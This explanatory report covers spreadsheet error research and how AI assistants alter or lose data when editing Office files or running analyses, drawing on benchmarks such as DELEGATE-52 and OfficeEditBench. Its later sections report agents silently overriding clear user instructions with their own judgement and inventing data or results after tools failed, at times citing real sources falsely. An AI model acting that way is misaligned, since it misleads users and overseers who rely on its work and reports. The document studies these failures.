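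Croll argues that the consulting company must have had a process for preventing errors. He calculates that if a quarter of all spreadsheets are clean, the chance that five in a row are clean is about one in 1,000. This probably overstates the case, because he singled out the company after seeing its results, and the volunteers chose which spreadsheets to submit.

### The dispute over how much errors matter

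Panko calls the research on spreadsheet errors "substantial, compelling, and unanimous". In his view, nearly every large spreadsheet contains an error, developers are far too confident, and only much more testing will help. Powell and colleagues concluded from the impact study that "many errors are benign". They suggest that developers watch the figures that matter and correct only the errors that affect them. Many of the developers they interviewed were not especially surprised by the errors. Some knew a formula wasn't quite right but had kept it because it gave the right answer, and others said nobody used the result any more.

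These positions conflict less than they seem to, because most spreadsheets can contain an error even if few contain a serious one. Bradley and McDaid quote Panko himself as writing that the issue is the number and seriousness of the errors. According to the critical review, professional auditors told him in 2003 that about 5% of spreadsheets had serious errors.

Researchers disagree mainly about whether developers notice the errors that matter. Panko and his co-author point out that a faulty program often crashes, whereas a faulty spreadsheet displays a wrong number, so its developer may never notice the mistake. The impact study partly supports them. In six of the 25 spreadsheets, at least one error changed a figure by more than $10 million, although the developers knew these files well. The researchers also saw no sign that people took more care when more was at stake. A staff rota for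 a medical practice was nearly perfect, while a financial firm's spreadsheets for calculating billions in tax were full of problems.

Some of the errors that had no effect could still produce wrong results later. Often a formula referred to the wrong cell, but that cell happened to contain the same value as the right one. The result becomes wrong as soon as one of the two values changes, so an error that didn't affect the developer may affect someone who reuses the file with new data.

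The 94% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often spreadsheets mislead people. The 44% from the impact study is a better guide, but it comes from 25 volunteers at five organisations, and Powell and colleagues call their conclusions hypotheses for further research.

### Evidence since 2020

No large audit of working spreadsheets appears to have come out since 2020, and recent publications often repeat older figures. *Spreadsheet quality assurance* (Poon, Lau and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 35 years of research and cited earlier work for the claim that about 94% of spreadsheets in use contain faults. A press item about the review was headlined *Study finds 94% of business spreadsheets have critical errors* (2024). The review did not audit any spreadsheets, and it uses "fault" for a defect such as an incorrect formula, whether or not anyone has seen a wrong result.

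Later research has also reused Panko's cell error rates. *Exploring Spreadsheet Use and Practices in a Technologically Constrained Setting* (2022) reports that auditing software found errors in 24 of 281 nested IF formulas in one organisation's spreadsheet. It also says that about 1,990 cells may contain undetected errors. The researchers calculated that number from Panko's published rates, so it is not evidence that those rates are correct.

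*Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) classifies 121 publicly reported spreadsheet failures from 1995 to 2026. Newspapers mostly report severe cases, so the collection can't show how common errors are, but it helps explain when they cause harm. The damage depended mainly on what people used the spreadsheet for. A £5.2 million arithmetic error contributed to the collapse of Conviviality, a British drinks company that was already fragile. After a similar kind of error in Snyder County, Pennsylvania, officials discovered about $330,000 of unexpected revenue.

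Thorne and Collins also expect AI assistants to make fewer small slips but to repeat the mistakes they do make, since a wrong formula may be wrong everywhere the assistant uses it. That would make errors cluster even more, though Thorne and Collins have no measurements of this yet.

### Errors in the data

All of these rates describe formulas, and the audits reveal much less about the data the formulas use. Only six of the 483 mistakes in the Dartmouth audits, affecting ten cells, were wrong input data. The audits could have missed others. The researchers explain in the impact study that they had no practical way to check input data because most spreadsheets did not document where it came from. According to the critical review, 45 managers interviewed by another team mentioned inaccurate data more often than any other problem.

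Data errors are also common among the public failures. Thorne and Collins attribute 36 of their 121 cases to mistakes in entering or handling data. California paid Sutter County about $105 million in education funding in 2026, more than four times the correct $25 million, because one row in a payment file had shifted. In Virginia in 2023, staff running a lottery with more than 40,000 entries sorted only part of the table. Either mistake can happen in a file whose formulas are all correct, so an auditor who reads only the formulas would miss it.

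## What AI assistants alter in the files they edit

Sutter County received the wrong funding because one row in a payment file had shifted. An AI assistant that rewrites a file can cause the same kind of damage, because it may have to reproduce hundreds of values that nobody asked it to change. The fullest evidence comes from DELEGATE-52, a test that Laban and colleagues at Microsoft published in April 2026. The three best models lost about a quarter of their documents' content over 20 edits. Other tests from 2026 check whether a single request in a spreadsheet, slide deck or Word file leaves everything outside the request unchanged.

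### Splitting a ledger and merging it again

Researchers normally measure damage by comparing the edited file with a correct version, but preparing correct versions by hand for hundreds of tasks is expensive. Laban and colleagues avoided this with a round-trip test, in which a model is told to make a change and then reverse it, and the researchers compare the result with the original.

One of their documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model has to split the ledger into files, one for each expense category, and then merge those files into a single ledger in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger, so any difference in content is damage. Each step takes place in a new session, so the model has no access to the original to copy when it merges the files.

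The researchers built 310 such task sets across the 52 domains, which range from accounting and recipes to crystallography and music notation. Each set has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word), five to ten reversible edits, and some irrelevant files. Nineteen models each made ten round trips per document, or 20 edits, with each round trip starting from the result of the previous one.

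A model could get a perfect score by returning the file unchanged. To check for this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 individual steps. The models attempted at least part of the edit in 93.8% of the steps, but only part of it in about one step in six. A partial edit is easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high.

### What a score of 75 means

Laban and colleagues wrote a comparison program for each domain. Each program has a parser that breaks a document into its meaningful parts and a formula that compares those parts before and after editing. For a recipe, the ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%, so a recipe that lost only its tips would score 80 out of 100.

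A score of 75 therefore means that a quarter of the weighted content was missing or wrong. Because the score measures weighted content rather than rows or cells, it is not directly comparable to the cell error rates from spreadsheet audits. It also excludes damage to parts of a document that the parser does not read.

### Results after 20 edits

All 19 models damaged documents, with an average loss of 50%. The table shows six of the models. Its last column gives the share of runs with at least one large failure, meaning a single round trip that lost 10 points or more.

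| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a large failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8 | 60.5 | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9 | 49.5 | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96% |

A good score after two edits is a poor guide to the score after 20. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 after two edits, but 48.3 and 64.1 after 20.

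The losses also do not compound at a constant rate. If GPT-5.4 had kept 94.3% of the remaining content in each of the ten round trips, it would have finished at 0.943^10, or about 56%, but it finished at 71.5%. Repetition probably explains part of the difference, because most documents had fewer than ten edits and the models had to do some twice. When Laban and colleagues made GPT-5.4 repeat one edit ten times, it finished about 20 points higher than with a mixture of edits. Users should therefore expect less damage than the main results suggest if they request the same routine change every week, and more if they keep requesting different changes.

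The researchers called a model "ready" for a domain if it scored at least 98 after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in 11 of the 52 domains. Python code was the only domain where most models reached it, and 17 of the 19 preserved it almost perfectly. Repetitive and numerical documents generally fared better than prose. That advantage may not extend to tables, since the "structured records" category averaged only 91.5 in single round trips with GPT-5.2, compared with 97.3 for science and engineering files.

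The Python result may not extend to other programming work. *When Modernization Breaks Working Code* (Mahmud, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) tested five models by having them update 100 old WordPress files to a newer version of the language PHP without changing what the code does. Before editing, 83 of the files passed every test, and after the best model's edits, 59 did. Each model broke between 32 and 51 working files and repaired at most ten. The models could not run the code, which makes the test harder than ordinary programming with an agent. Most of the failed tests came from files that no longer loaded, so a user would notice that damage the first time the program ran, unlike damage to a ledger that still opens.

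### A few large failures cause most of the loss

Most round trips did little harm and a few did a great deal, so the averages can be misread as a small loss with every edit. Laban and colleagues attribute about 80% of the total loss to large failures, and their figures for individual models range from 81% to 97%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had large failures in 38% of its runs. These failures lowered its score by an average of 19.2 points across all runs, or about 50 points per affected document (19.2 / 0.38). The same calculation gives about 48 points for GPT-5.4. The better models had fewer large failures and had them later.

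For a user, the risk is therefore closer to occasional severe damage than to gradual decline. A user could watch Gemini 3.1 Pro complete ten round trips without a serious problem, conclude that it was safe, and then lose half of the next document. Large failures also occurred in the first round trip, in about one in 15 runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about one in seven each for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

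### Missing content and altered content

Laban and colleagues also separated deletion from corruption, which here means only content that is still present but wrong. To do this, they counted elements, such as ledger entries, in the 38 domains where a count makes sense. Suppose a ledger with 100 entries comes back with 90 and a score of 75. The ten missing entries account for 10 of the 25 lost points, and the researchers attribute the other 15 to corruption.

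Deletion explained 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, two of the weakest models, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models differ less when the researchers label each failure by type, with deletion making up between 28% and 43% of failures for every model. Counting can also hide deletions. If a model drops five entries and invents five others, the total stays the same and the method records only corruption.

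When a weak model loses part of a ledger, the file gets shorter, and a row count or a quick look at the end may reveal the loss. A stronger model is more likely to return a ledger of the right length with some wrong amounts or dates. Those entries look like their neighbours, so the reader has to compare them with the original to find them. Upgrading to a better model can therefore reduce the damage but make the remaining errors harder to see.

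Laban and colleagues describe these errors as silent, but their scores measure the amount of damage, not whether a person would have noticed it. A large error that deletes half a document is easy to notice, but a person may well miss one that assigns half the expenses to the wrong dates.

### Larger files, irrelevant files and tools

Varying the test conditions for a few GPT models had larger effects after more edits. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 with 1,000-token documents and 59.9 with 10,000-token documents. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two edits but 3.6 points after 20.

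The test files are small by office standards. At roughly 20 tokens a row, the repair company's table of 20,000 jobs would be 400,000 tokens, 40 times the largest size in the test. An assistant will normally write code to change a table that large instead of retyping it, which leads to different kinds of mistakes.

Irrelevant files also lowered scores, although none of them conflicted with the task. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two edits and by 6.3 points after 20. Across four models, the gain after 20 edits ranged from about 3 to 8 points. Giving an assistant only the files it needs is a simple precaution.

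More surprisingly, tools did not help in this test. In the main experiment, the models had to write out each edited document in full. Laban and colleagues then gave four GPT models a basic harness, the software that lets a model read files, write files and run code. The four models scored an average of 6 points lower with these tools than without them, even though the tools let a model change one line and leave the rest alone. GPT-5.4's score fell from 71.5 to 68.3.

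The researchers offer two explanations for the penalty. The tools gave the models two to five times as much text to read, and the tasks required an understanding of the text that a short program could not provide. Even with the tools, the models often rewrote whole files. GPT-4.1 used code for only 10% of its edits, and GPT-5.4 for 45%. The penalty was 9 points for GPT-4.1 and 3 for GPT-5.4, so a newer model with better tools might benefit from them.

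### What the round trip leaves out

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, written after the paper had attracted attention, explains the research's limits. It reports a loss of roughly 19% to 34% over 20 edits for strong models, and less than 1% for Python. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of long jobs with little human review, not a measure of how well AI products serve their users. It also says that products on the market can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised tools, but gives no measurements of this.

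The lack of review probably matters most. No person checked the documents between edits, so every error passed into the next round trip. In practice, a user who noticed a large failure would go back to the previous version and try again. Large failures account for most of the loss, so review after each edit could prevent much of it if the reviewer notices these failures.

Other features of the test could make it too lenient. Laban and colleagues argue that real work involves larger files, more irrelevant material and vaguer instructions than their simulation, all of which should increase the damage. The 25% figure could therefore be too high or too low for everyday use, so the comparisons between conditions are more useful than the figure itself.

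The score also combines two edits. Someone who wants a ledger split by category doesn't need to merge it again, but the score includes any damage from the merging. The test can't show whether both edits did equal harm, but if they did, GPT-5.4's score of 94.3 after one round trip would correspond to about 97 for each edit (0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 0.94).

Some mistakes cancel out and can't be seen in the final ledger. If the model puts a travel expense in the food file, the entry returns to its correct place when the files are merged by date. The ledger then gets a perfect score, even though the split the user asked for was wrong.

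Finally, a round trip works only for edits that can be exactly reversed, so it excludes requests such as improving the style of a report. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) studied such requests in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, using essays people wrote in 2021. Even when asked only to correct grammar, the models changed the meaning of the text, and their revisions changed it more than human revisions of the same essays did.

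### Newer models

All the models tested in DELEGATE-52 predate the current ones, and no scores on it for the Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 or Gemini 4 families appear to be public. Final scores rose steeply among the earlier models, from 14.7 for GPT-4o (November 2024 version) to 71.5 for GPT-5.4 (March 2026).

Findings about language models often go out of date quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 well-known findings on 20 models released up to September 2026. They classified 44% as expired, meaning a fifth or less of the original effect remained, and another 34% as weakened. One expired finding was that models struggle to find facts in the middle of long texts. Laban and colleagues cite research on that weakness when discussing the harm from longer inputs, so the effects of file size and irrelevant files may also have shrunk.

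However, greater ability does not remove every cause of unrequested changes. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 clear and lawful business requests, such as drafting agreed payment terms, and counted how often each model weakened or altered an instruction without mentioning it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 42.8% of the requests, Claude Fable 5.2 for 29.7%, Gemini 4 Neon for 13.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol for 12.4%. The 13 non-Claude models averaged 5.8%.

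AlShikh measured changes to the user's instructions, not to data, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often the same models would damage the contents of a file. But the results suggest a cause other than copying errors. When AlShikh challenged the Claude models about 65 of the changes, they admitted in about three-quarters of the cases that they had substituted their own judgement. A model that changes a payment term to fit its own judgement may still do so after it gets better at copying text.

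### Single requests in Office files

A newer study, *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026), tested three assistants on OfficeEditBench, a set of 170 file-editing tasks in Excel, PowerPoint and Word. The assistants were OpenAI's Codex, with a model labelled gpt-6-sol, and two Chinese products, WorkBuddy and Doubao. Unlike DELEGATE-52, OfficeEditBench involves one request at a time and checks the requested change separately from the rest of the file.

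In one task, a workbook gives California's electricity total for January as 20,705,477 megawatt-hours, but the correct figure is 20,075,477. The assistant has to correct the workbook, the chart in a slide deck and the conclusions that depend on the number, without changing the raw records or the data for other months and states. A task counts as passed only if every check succeeds.

| Task level | WorkBuddy | Doubao | Codex |
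|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: one small edit in one file (50 tasks) | 43 (86%) | 29 (58%) | 42 (84%) |
| Medium: business edits, sometimes in linked files (70 tasks) | 37 (53%) | 35 (50%) | 44 (63%) |
| Hard: linked changes across three files (50 tasks) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unrequested changes are clearest in the easy tasks, where Codex made the requested edit correctly in all 50 but failed eight because of something else it had changed. All eight were among the set's 20 spreadsheets, and in each a hidden worksheet called Lists had become visible. This does not damage any numbers, but it could matter if someone had hidden the sheet to keep readers from seeing it.

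On the medium tasks, Codex made every requested change correctly in 49 files, but five of those (10%) failed a preservation check. WorkBuddy made every requested change correctly in 45 files, of which eight (18%) failed a preservation check.

The zeros on the hard tasks are weaker evidence of collateral damage. The assistants nearly always delivered files that opened, but none had all the requested changes right, so they would have failed even if the assistants had changed nothing else. The files are also very large, with at least 160,000 spreadsheet rows in each set.

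### Lost formulas and lost conditions

Some of the damage in OfficeEditBench leaves the visible content correct. In one workbook, WorkBuddy produced the right average, but the cell no longer updated when the source data changed. The person who ran the test said WorkBuddy had replaced the AVERAGE formula with a fixed number. This fault, called hard-coding, also topped the list of errors in the Dartmouth audits, and a reader can't find it by looking only at the displayed values.

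In another task, WorkBuddy changed a payment deadline to 30 days after acceptance, as requested, but dropped the condition that the invoice must meet the contract's requirements. The new sentence reads normally, so only someone who remembers the old one would notice that the condition is gone.

*DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports similar damage, which it calls destructive editing, in a set of 210 tasks that also includes PDF files. Examples include broken formulas, lost validation rules (which restrict what a user may enter in a cell), and tables that looked right after agents patched them but had the wrong underlying structure. More often, agents produced plausible output that did not meet the requirements, such as a spreadsheet with fixed values where the task called for formulas.

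The best combination, GPT-5.5 running in Codex with extra written guidance on each file type, passed 67.1% of the tasks. Averaged over all models and harnesses, including some small models, agents did better on Excel than on any other format when the task was a single edit. But when a task required a series of connected changes within one file, they passed only 5.8% of the Excel tasks and 23.3% of the PDF tasks. Jiang and colleagues attribute the drop on Excel to the links between cells, since one wrong reference can affect a whole workbook, while a change to one PDF page usually doesn't affect the others.

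GPT-5.5's pass rate depended heavily on the harness. It passed 13.8% of the tasks with a fixed menu of document tools and 64.8% in Codex, where it could write and run its own programs but didn't have the extra guidance. This supports Microsoft's warning against treating the basic harness in DELEGATE-52 as typical of finished products.

### How to read the pass rates

A task can fail without the file being damaged. In DocOps, a task also fails if the agent runs out of time or delivers nothing. OfficeEditBench's checker sometimes rejects good work. It failed Codex for entering the exact electricity figure, 20.075477 million, because the reference answer had rounded it to 20.0755 million. Wu and Wu have not yet compared this checker's verdicts with human judgements. Jiang and colleagues made that comparison for 128 DocOps results, and their checker agreed with a human reviewer on 122.

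People also do badly under all-or-nothing scoring. *WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 280 formatting tasks in Word. When the instructions listed every change, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 passed 62.9% of the tasks and people passed 50.0%. People got slightly more of the individual settings right (85.1% against 82.3%), but one mistake was enough to fail a task. Neither OfficeEditBench nor DocOps reports how people would score on its tasks, so their pass rates can't show whether an assistant is more error-prone than a person.

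Some changes come from the software that saves the file. *EditPPT* (2026), a study of slide editing, opened and saved 28 slide decks without editing them, then compared how the slides looked. Saving through LibreOffice altered a median of 4.5% of the shapes in a deck. Google Slides altered a median of 19.4% and could not process nine of the decks. A tool that edited the file format directly altered none. An assistant that works through a program like LibreOffice or Google Slides may therefore return a file with unrequested changes even if it carried out the request perfectly. The user can tell whether the assistant or the program caused them only by saving an unedited copy through the same program.

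## How AI assistants change data during an analysis

When an assistant edits a workbook, the user can compare the new file with the old one, but an analysis often leaves less to compare. The assistant usually writes a short program in Python or R that reads the table, cleans it and calculates a result. The cleaned table may exist only in memory while the program runs. The user receives an average or a chart, and a change to the data may alter that result only slightly.

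### Reading the file

Autoconversion also happens in code. Any program that opens a CSV file has to decide which columns are numbers. Python programs commonly use pandas, a free library for working with tables, which infers column types unless the programmer specifies them. In *python how to keep leading zeros with dataframe to csv*, the Stack Overflow user tktktk0711 saved a table containing the entry 00010 and got back 10, because pandas had converted the column to integers. Excel also drops leading zeros this way.

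By default, pandas also treats certain words as missing values, including "NA", "N/A", "NULL" and "None". But "NA" is the country code for Namibia, and "None" may be a patient's answer to a question about allergies. Declaring the column as text preserves leading zeros but not these words, because pandas still looks for missing values in text columns. The programmer has to turn off this check with a separate setting.

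R's readr library guesses each column's type from a sample of the rows, and readr's *column types* advises users to specify the types themselves in most cases. In *tidyverse*, a reply on an R mailing list, Dunlap (2021) points out that readr keeps numbers with a leading zero as text, which suits American postcodes. But according to R4DS's *Controlling column types*, a set of teaching notes, readr reads a column containing only F and T as true/false values. In a file from a women's clinic, a sex column containing only F would become all FALSE.

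| Entry in the file | Excel | pandas | readr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00123 | 123 | 123 | 00123 |
| MAR7 | a date | MAR7 | MAR7 |
| NA | NA | missing | missing |
| F, in a column with only F | F | F | FALSE |

Neither library would have turned the repair company's identifiers into dates when opening the file. However, another program, or another version of the same library, may change data that these leave intact. An older pandas guide, *IO tools (text, CSV, HDF5, …)*, describes a column of a million numbers and two letters in which pandas stored 262,144 entries as text and the rest as numbers. Current versions normally reread such a column to give it a single type.

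### Parsing dates

An assistant's code can misread dates when it converts a text column to dates. Unless the code specifies a format, pandas infers one from the first entry and applies it to the whole column. Suppose a European file begins with 04/10/2018, meaning 4 October. By default, pandas reads this as 10 April and applies the same month-first order to every other row. When it reaches 15/04/2018, it stops with an error because 15 is not a valid month.

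That error is useful, but the "coerce" option suppresses it by replacing every entry that does not fit the inferred format with a missing value. In a file with one entry for each day of a non-leap year, pandas would then blank the 221 dates after the 12th of a month. It would swap day and month in another 132 and get only 12 right, those where the day and month are the same number, such as 5 May. If the file had begun with 15/04/2018, pandas would have inferred the correct format, so sorting the rows differently can change the result.

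A user would probably notice if most of the dates disappeared. The loss is harder to see if only one branch writes its dates in a different format. This could explain the repair company's 150 missing rows, because the assistant's code may have blanked the dates it could not read and then dropped every row without a date.

Other steps have similar options. Pandas normally stops with an error when a row has too many fields, but one option makes it skip such rows without a warning. Another option blanks any text in a column of numbers, where the default is also an error. These options take effect only if the assistant chooses them when it writes the code. An agent that keeps revising its program until it runs without errors could easily end up with one of them, but no study appears to have counted how often this happens.

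### Handling blanks

Blanks can remove rows from a result even if the assistant never deletes anything. When pandas calculates totals by group, it leaves out rows with no group label unless the code says otherwise. In an example from its documentation, a column contains the values 12, 33, 123 and 1, and the row with 33 has no label. The group totals are 13 and 123, which add up to 136 instead of the column's full 169. In a table of sales by country code, pandas would by default read Namibia's code, NA, as missing and then leave Namibia out of the totals.

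Many data sets mark missing values with a code such as −1 instead of a blank. *Lost in the Pipeline* (2025), a test of how well language models prepare data, found that general-purpose models reliably detected empty cells but struggled with codes such as −1 or a dash. If three repairs cost 80 euros each and a fourth has the code −1, an assistant that treats the code as a price will report an average of 59.75 euros.

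Filling blanks can also make a result look more certain than it is. Suppose an assistant fills the blank tenth of a column with the average of the other values. The average stays the same, but the column now appears to have more data and less variation. As a result, the standard error of the average, the usual measure of its uncertainty, is about 10% too small.

### Duplicates, outliers and categories

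To remove duplicates, the assistant has to decide which columns make two rows the same. Two repair jobs with the same date, branch and cost could be one job entered twice or two separate jobs, and only the identifier shows which. If the jobs are separate and the code ignores the identifier, it deletes the record of a real job. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, lists removing duplicates by the wrong columns or in the wrong order among the coding errors it uses to classify agents' failures.

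Removing outliers can have a larger effect. If a branch did 99 repairs at 80 euros and one at 5,000, its average is about 129 euros. An assistant that discards the expensive repair as an outlier will report 80, which is right if the 5,000 was a typing error but badly wrong if the branch replaced a whole heating system.

Recoding categories can lose data when the program's list of allowed values is incomplete. According to the older guide, pandas turns any value outside a declared list of categories into a missing value. If the assistant's code uses last year's list of branches, jobs at newer branches lose their branch label. Grouping by branch then drops those jobs from the results.

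### Joining tables

A join combines two tables by matching rows on a shared column, called the key. Differences in data type can prevent matches. For example, the text 00123 does not equal the number 123. *DataSage* (2025) describes an agent that joined a sales table, whose dates were stored as text, to a marketing table with true dates. No dates matched, so the result was empty. An empty table is easy to notice, but if only some keys fail to match, the table is just shorter, which is easier to miss.

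A join can also create rows. An agent that Yan and colleagues audited had to place two top-five rankings side by side, but combined them without a key. This paired every entry in one ranking with every entry in the other, producing a tidy table of 25 rows instead of five. Missing key values can have the same effect, because pandas matches them to each other. If two tables each contain 20 rows with no identifier, joining them on the identifier adds 400 rows of false matches.

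### Preparing survey data with small models

Documentation shows which errors are possible, but not how often assistants make them. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (Nixon, Wright and colleagues, 2026) measured how well eight models prepared data from Next Steps, a survey that has followed young people in England from age 14 to 32. The models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and small enough to run on a personal computer. Researchers with confidential data often need such models because they aren't allowed to send the data to an outside service.

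Experienced researchers had already written and reviewed scripts that turn the raw survey answers into a clean data set, which served as the reference. Nixon and colleagues divided the work into 20 tasks covering 102 variables, such as ethnicity, income and housing tenure. For each task, a model received the raw files, a description of their codes and detailed instructions, then wrote and ran an R script. Each model tried every task three times.

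The researchers compared the output with the reference cell by cell. They counted a categorical variable as correct if at least 95% of its cells matched, while numerical variables had to match almost exactly. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Variables created | Correct, of those created | Correct, ignoring missing values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.7% | 86.2% | 94.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 99.3% | 82.2% | 86.5% |
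| GPT-OSS-20B | 98.0% | 79.3% | 89.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.7% | 62.9% | 79.8% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 95.4% | 55.1% | 80.5% |

Even Ministral, the weakest model that produced valid output, created 95% of the requested columns, so checking that every column exists would have revealed little. An eighth model failed visibly, producing no valid data because it could not follow the format for calling tools. Much of the error came from missing values. For six of the seven working models, between 46% and 72% of the wrong variables no longer counted as wrong when the comparison ignored missing values.

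The models did best on variables with standard definitions. All seven prepared the language and region variables correctly in every attempt, but none ever completed housing tenure, which depends on categories specific to this survey. Shorter instructions, which are closer to what most users write, lowered the best score from 86.2% to 63.1%. Some of that drop may reflect reasonable choices that differed from the reference, since the short instructions left more decisions to the models.

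The 95% threshold is also lenient. The repair company's identifier column would easily count as correct, even with 27 of its 20,000 entries turned into dates. When Nixon and colleagues required every cell to match, scores fell steeply.

### Rerunning regressions on the models' data

To see whether the errors mattered, the researchers ran six simple regressions on the reference data and on data from the best and worst models. Three compared groups by body mass index and three by income at age 32. Gemma's data gave exactly the same coefficients as the reference in all six. Ministral's data gave nearly the same results for body mass index, but not for income:

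| Income difference in pounds (95% interval) | Reference data | Ministral's data |
|---|---|---|
| White and Black African people | 54 (−6 to 114) | 165 (106 to 224) |
| In paid work at 19 and others | −39 (−64 to −12) | 11 (−15 to 36) |
| Men and women | 46 (25 to 67) | 38 (17 to 59) |

A researcher using the reference data could not rule out that the two ethnic groups had the same income, but would report a large and clear gap using Ministral's data. The difference linked to paid work at 19 changed direction and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

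This happened because Ministral had mislabelled a single code, giving a group of missing incomes the value 1 instead of −1. People to whom the question did not apply therefore appeared to have an income. The body mass index results barely changed because they did not use the income variable, so a user who checked only those results would have had good reason to trust the file.

Ministral's scripts ran without warnings and the variables looked normal. Only the cell-by-cell comparison revealed the errors. Most users can't make that comparison because it requires a correct version of the data, and if they had one, they would not need the assistant.

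Most of these were requested changes done wrongly, so the study does not measure how often models make changes nobody asked for. It also provides little evidence about the strongest current models, which are much larger. People also make mistakes when preparing data. Nixon and colleagues cite a review that found coding errors in a quarter of the papers it assessed from major economics and political science journals.

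### The missing rates for unrequested cleaning

No published study appears to measure how often current assistants fill blanks, drop rows or remove outliers without being asked during an analysis. *Lost in the Pipeline* tested how models fill missing values, but it asked them to do so. It also found that GPT, when asked to standardise data, often normalised it instead, for example by rescaling the numbers. Bertran and colleagues let their AI analysts decide how to clean the data and handle missing values, so those choices were part of the assigned task.

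The gap exists partly because tests of data analysis usually score the final answer and not the data behind it. To measure unrequested cleaning directly, researchers would have to plant blanks, duplicates and extreme values in a table, compare the data that entered the calculation with the original, and check which changes the assistant mentioned in its reply. Until someone does this with current models, any estimate of how often these changes happen is a guess.

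### Replacing unavailable data with invented values

The most serious change is making up values for data the assistant could not obtain. In the published cases, this often begins with an ordinary problem, such as an unreadable table or a program that will not run.

In *GenoMAS* (2025), a study of agents that analyse gene data, an agent could not read which patients in a heart-disease data set had the condition. It assigned the labels at random and linked them to the real gene measurements, so any pattern between the two was noise. The combined table passed an automatic check because the random labels were spread plausibly across the groups. The researchers saw this in only two data sets, and in both the agent noted that it had created synthetic data "for testing purposes only", so a person who read the log could have caught it.

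*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that was combining the results of published feeding trials. A tool reported that the tables in one source were images it could not read, and it did not estimate the numbers. The agent then reconstructed average weights from fragments of text and an assumed baseline, and calculated effects with precise p-values. Some of the agent's other inputs were genuine, and it called the step a reconstruction, but its main conclusion relied on invented data.

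Agents have also invented results after their own code failed. *PRBench* (2026), which asked agents to reproduce physics papers, found several cases in which an agent wrote plausible simulation code, ran into errors or slow performance, and delivered made-up output files in the required format. In one task, the numbers were wrong by several orders of magnitude. Checking only the file format would miss this error, though a physicist might notice it.

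*From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) reports the same problem in its earth-science agents. Early versions published invented climate averages with high confidence and falsely cited real data sets as their source. The developers banned such substitutes, and a tool that can't reach its source must now report a failure and name what is missing. Invented values can also be roughly right. One agent gave a city's distance from the coast as about 392 kilometres, a figure that came from the model's training and not from any of its data. Nothing in the answer distinguished it from the measured values.

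None of these cases shows how often AI assistants invent results in ordinary use. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* calls it rare. Bertran and colleagues saw some entirely invented results in pilot runs, so they had another AI model screen all 4,946 runs of the main study. It rejected about a third, but for several reasons, such as answering the wrong question. Among runs with neutral instructions, it rejected 5% to 29%, depending on which model did the analysis. If the screening caught every invented result, such results were no more common than that in those runs. The four models that did the analyses date from 2025, and no comparable figures for the newest models appear to be public.

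### Errors turned into plausible reports

Sometimes the invention starts with an error message that reaches the model as if it were data. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied this in a personal assistant that had been running on one Mac since March 2026. The assistant performed about 40 scheduled jobs, such as summarising notes and sending daily digests. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 failures that went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and sorted them into five classes:

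| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the computer or its software | 1 | A messaging app split long messages at an undocumented length |
| Wrong assumptions in the design | 4 | A model left out one line, and every later field shifted by one place |
| Errors lost or stripped of their cause | 5 | A service had used up its quota, but the alert gave only a generic error code |
| Errors turned into invented content | 4 | A digest announced a software release that had not happened |
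| Skipped steps and faulty diagnostic tools | 8 | A new daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

Several of these changes could happen in any automated system. The shifted fields, for instance, resemble the shifted row in Sutter County's payment file. Wu thinks that only systems built on language models invent content, and considers this the most dangerous class of change.

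In the clearest case, an invalid character in text from the web truncated a request to a model, and the model's server returned an error. The program wrote the error message to the same channel as its results, so it ended up in the notes for the nightly summary. A second model, assigned to find themes in those notes, wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. Every component had worked as designed. The most important repair was a single code change that sent error messages to a separate channel.

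The same could happen in data analysis if a failed download leaves an error page where the program expects a table. But Wu's cases involve text, not numbers, so they show how errors can become content but not how often an assistant's figures come from errors.

People found about 70% of the failures by reading the output and noticing something odd. The system's 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks kept passing during most of the incidents. Wu found reading the output productive enough to set aside half an hour a week for it.

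This figure comes from one system with one unusually attentive operator, and Wu does not expect it to hold elsewhere. Wu and an AI model that helped run the system classified the failures, with no independent check. The comparison with automated tests is also partly circular, because the collection excludes failures that a test caught immediately.

The collection contains only failures that somebody eventually discovered, so the 70% is not a detection rate. If a reader noticed 15 of the 22 failures but another 22 were still undiscovered, the reader's detection rate would be 15 out of 44, or 34%. The discoveries also began with someone remarking that, for example, a digest looked shallow or had not arrived. A wrong income code in a column of normal-looking codes is much harder to notice.

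## Setting up the job and recording what was changed

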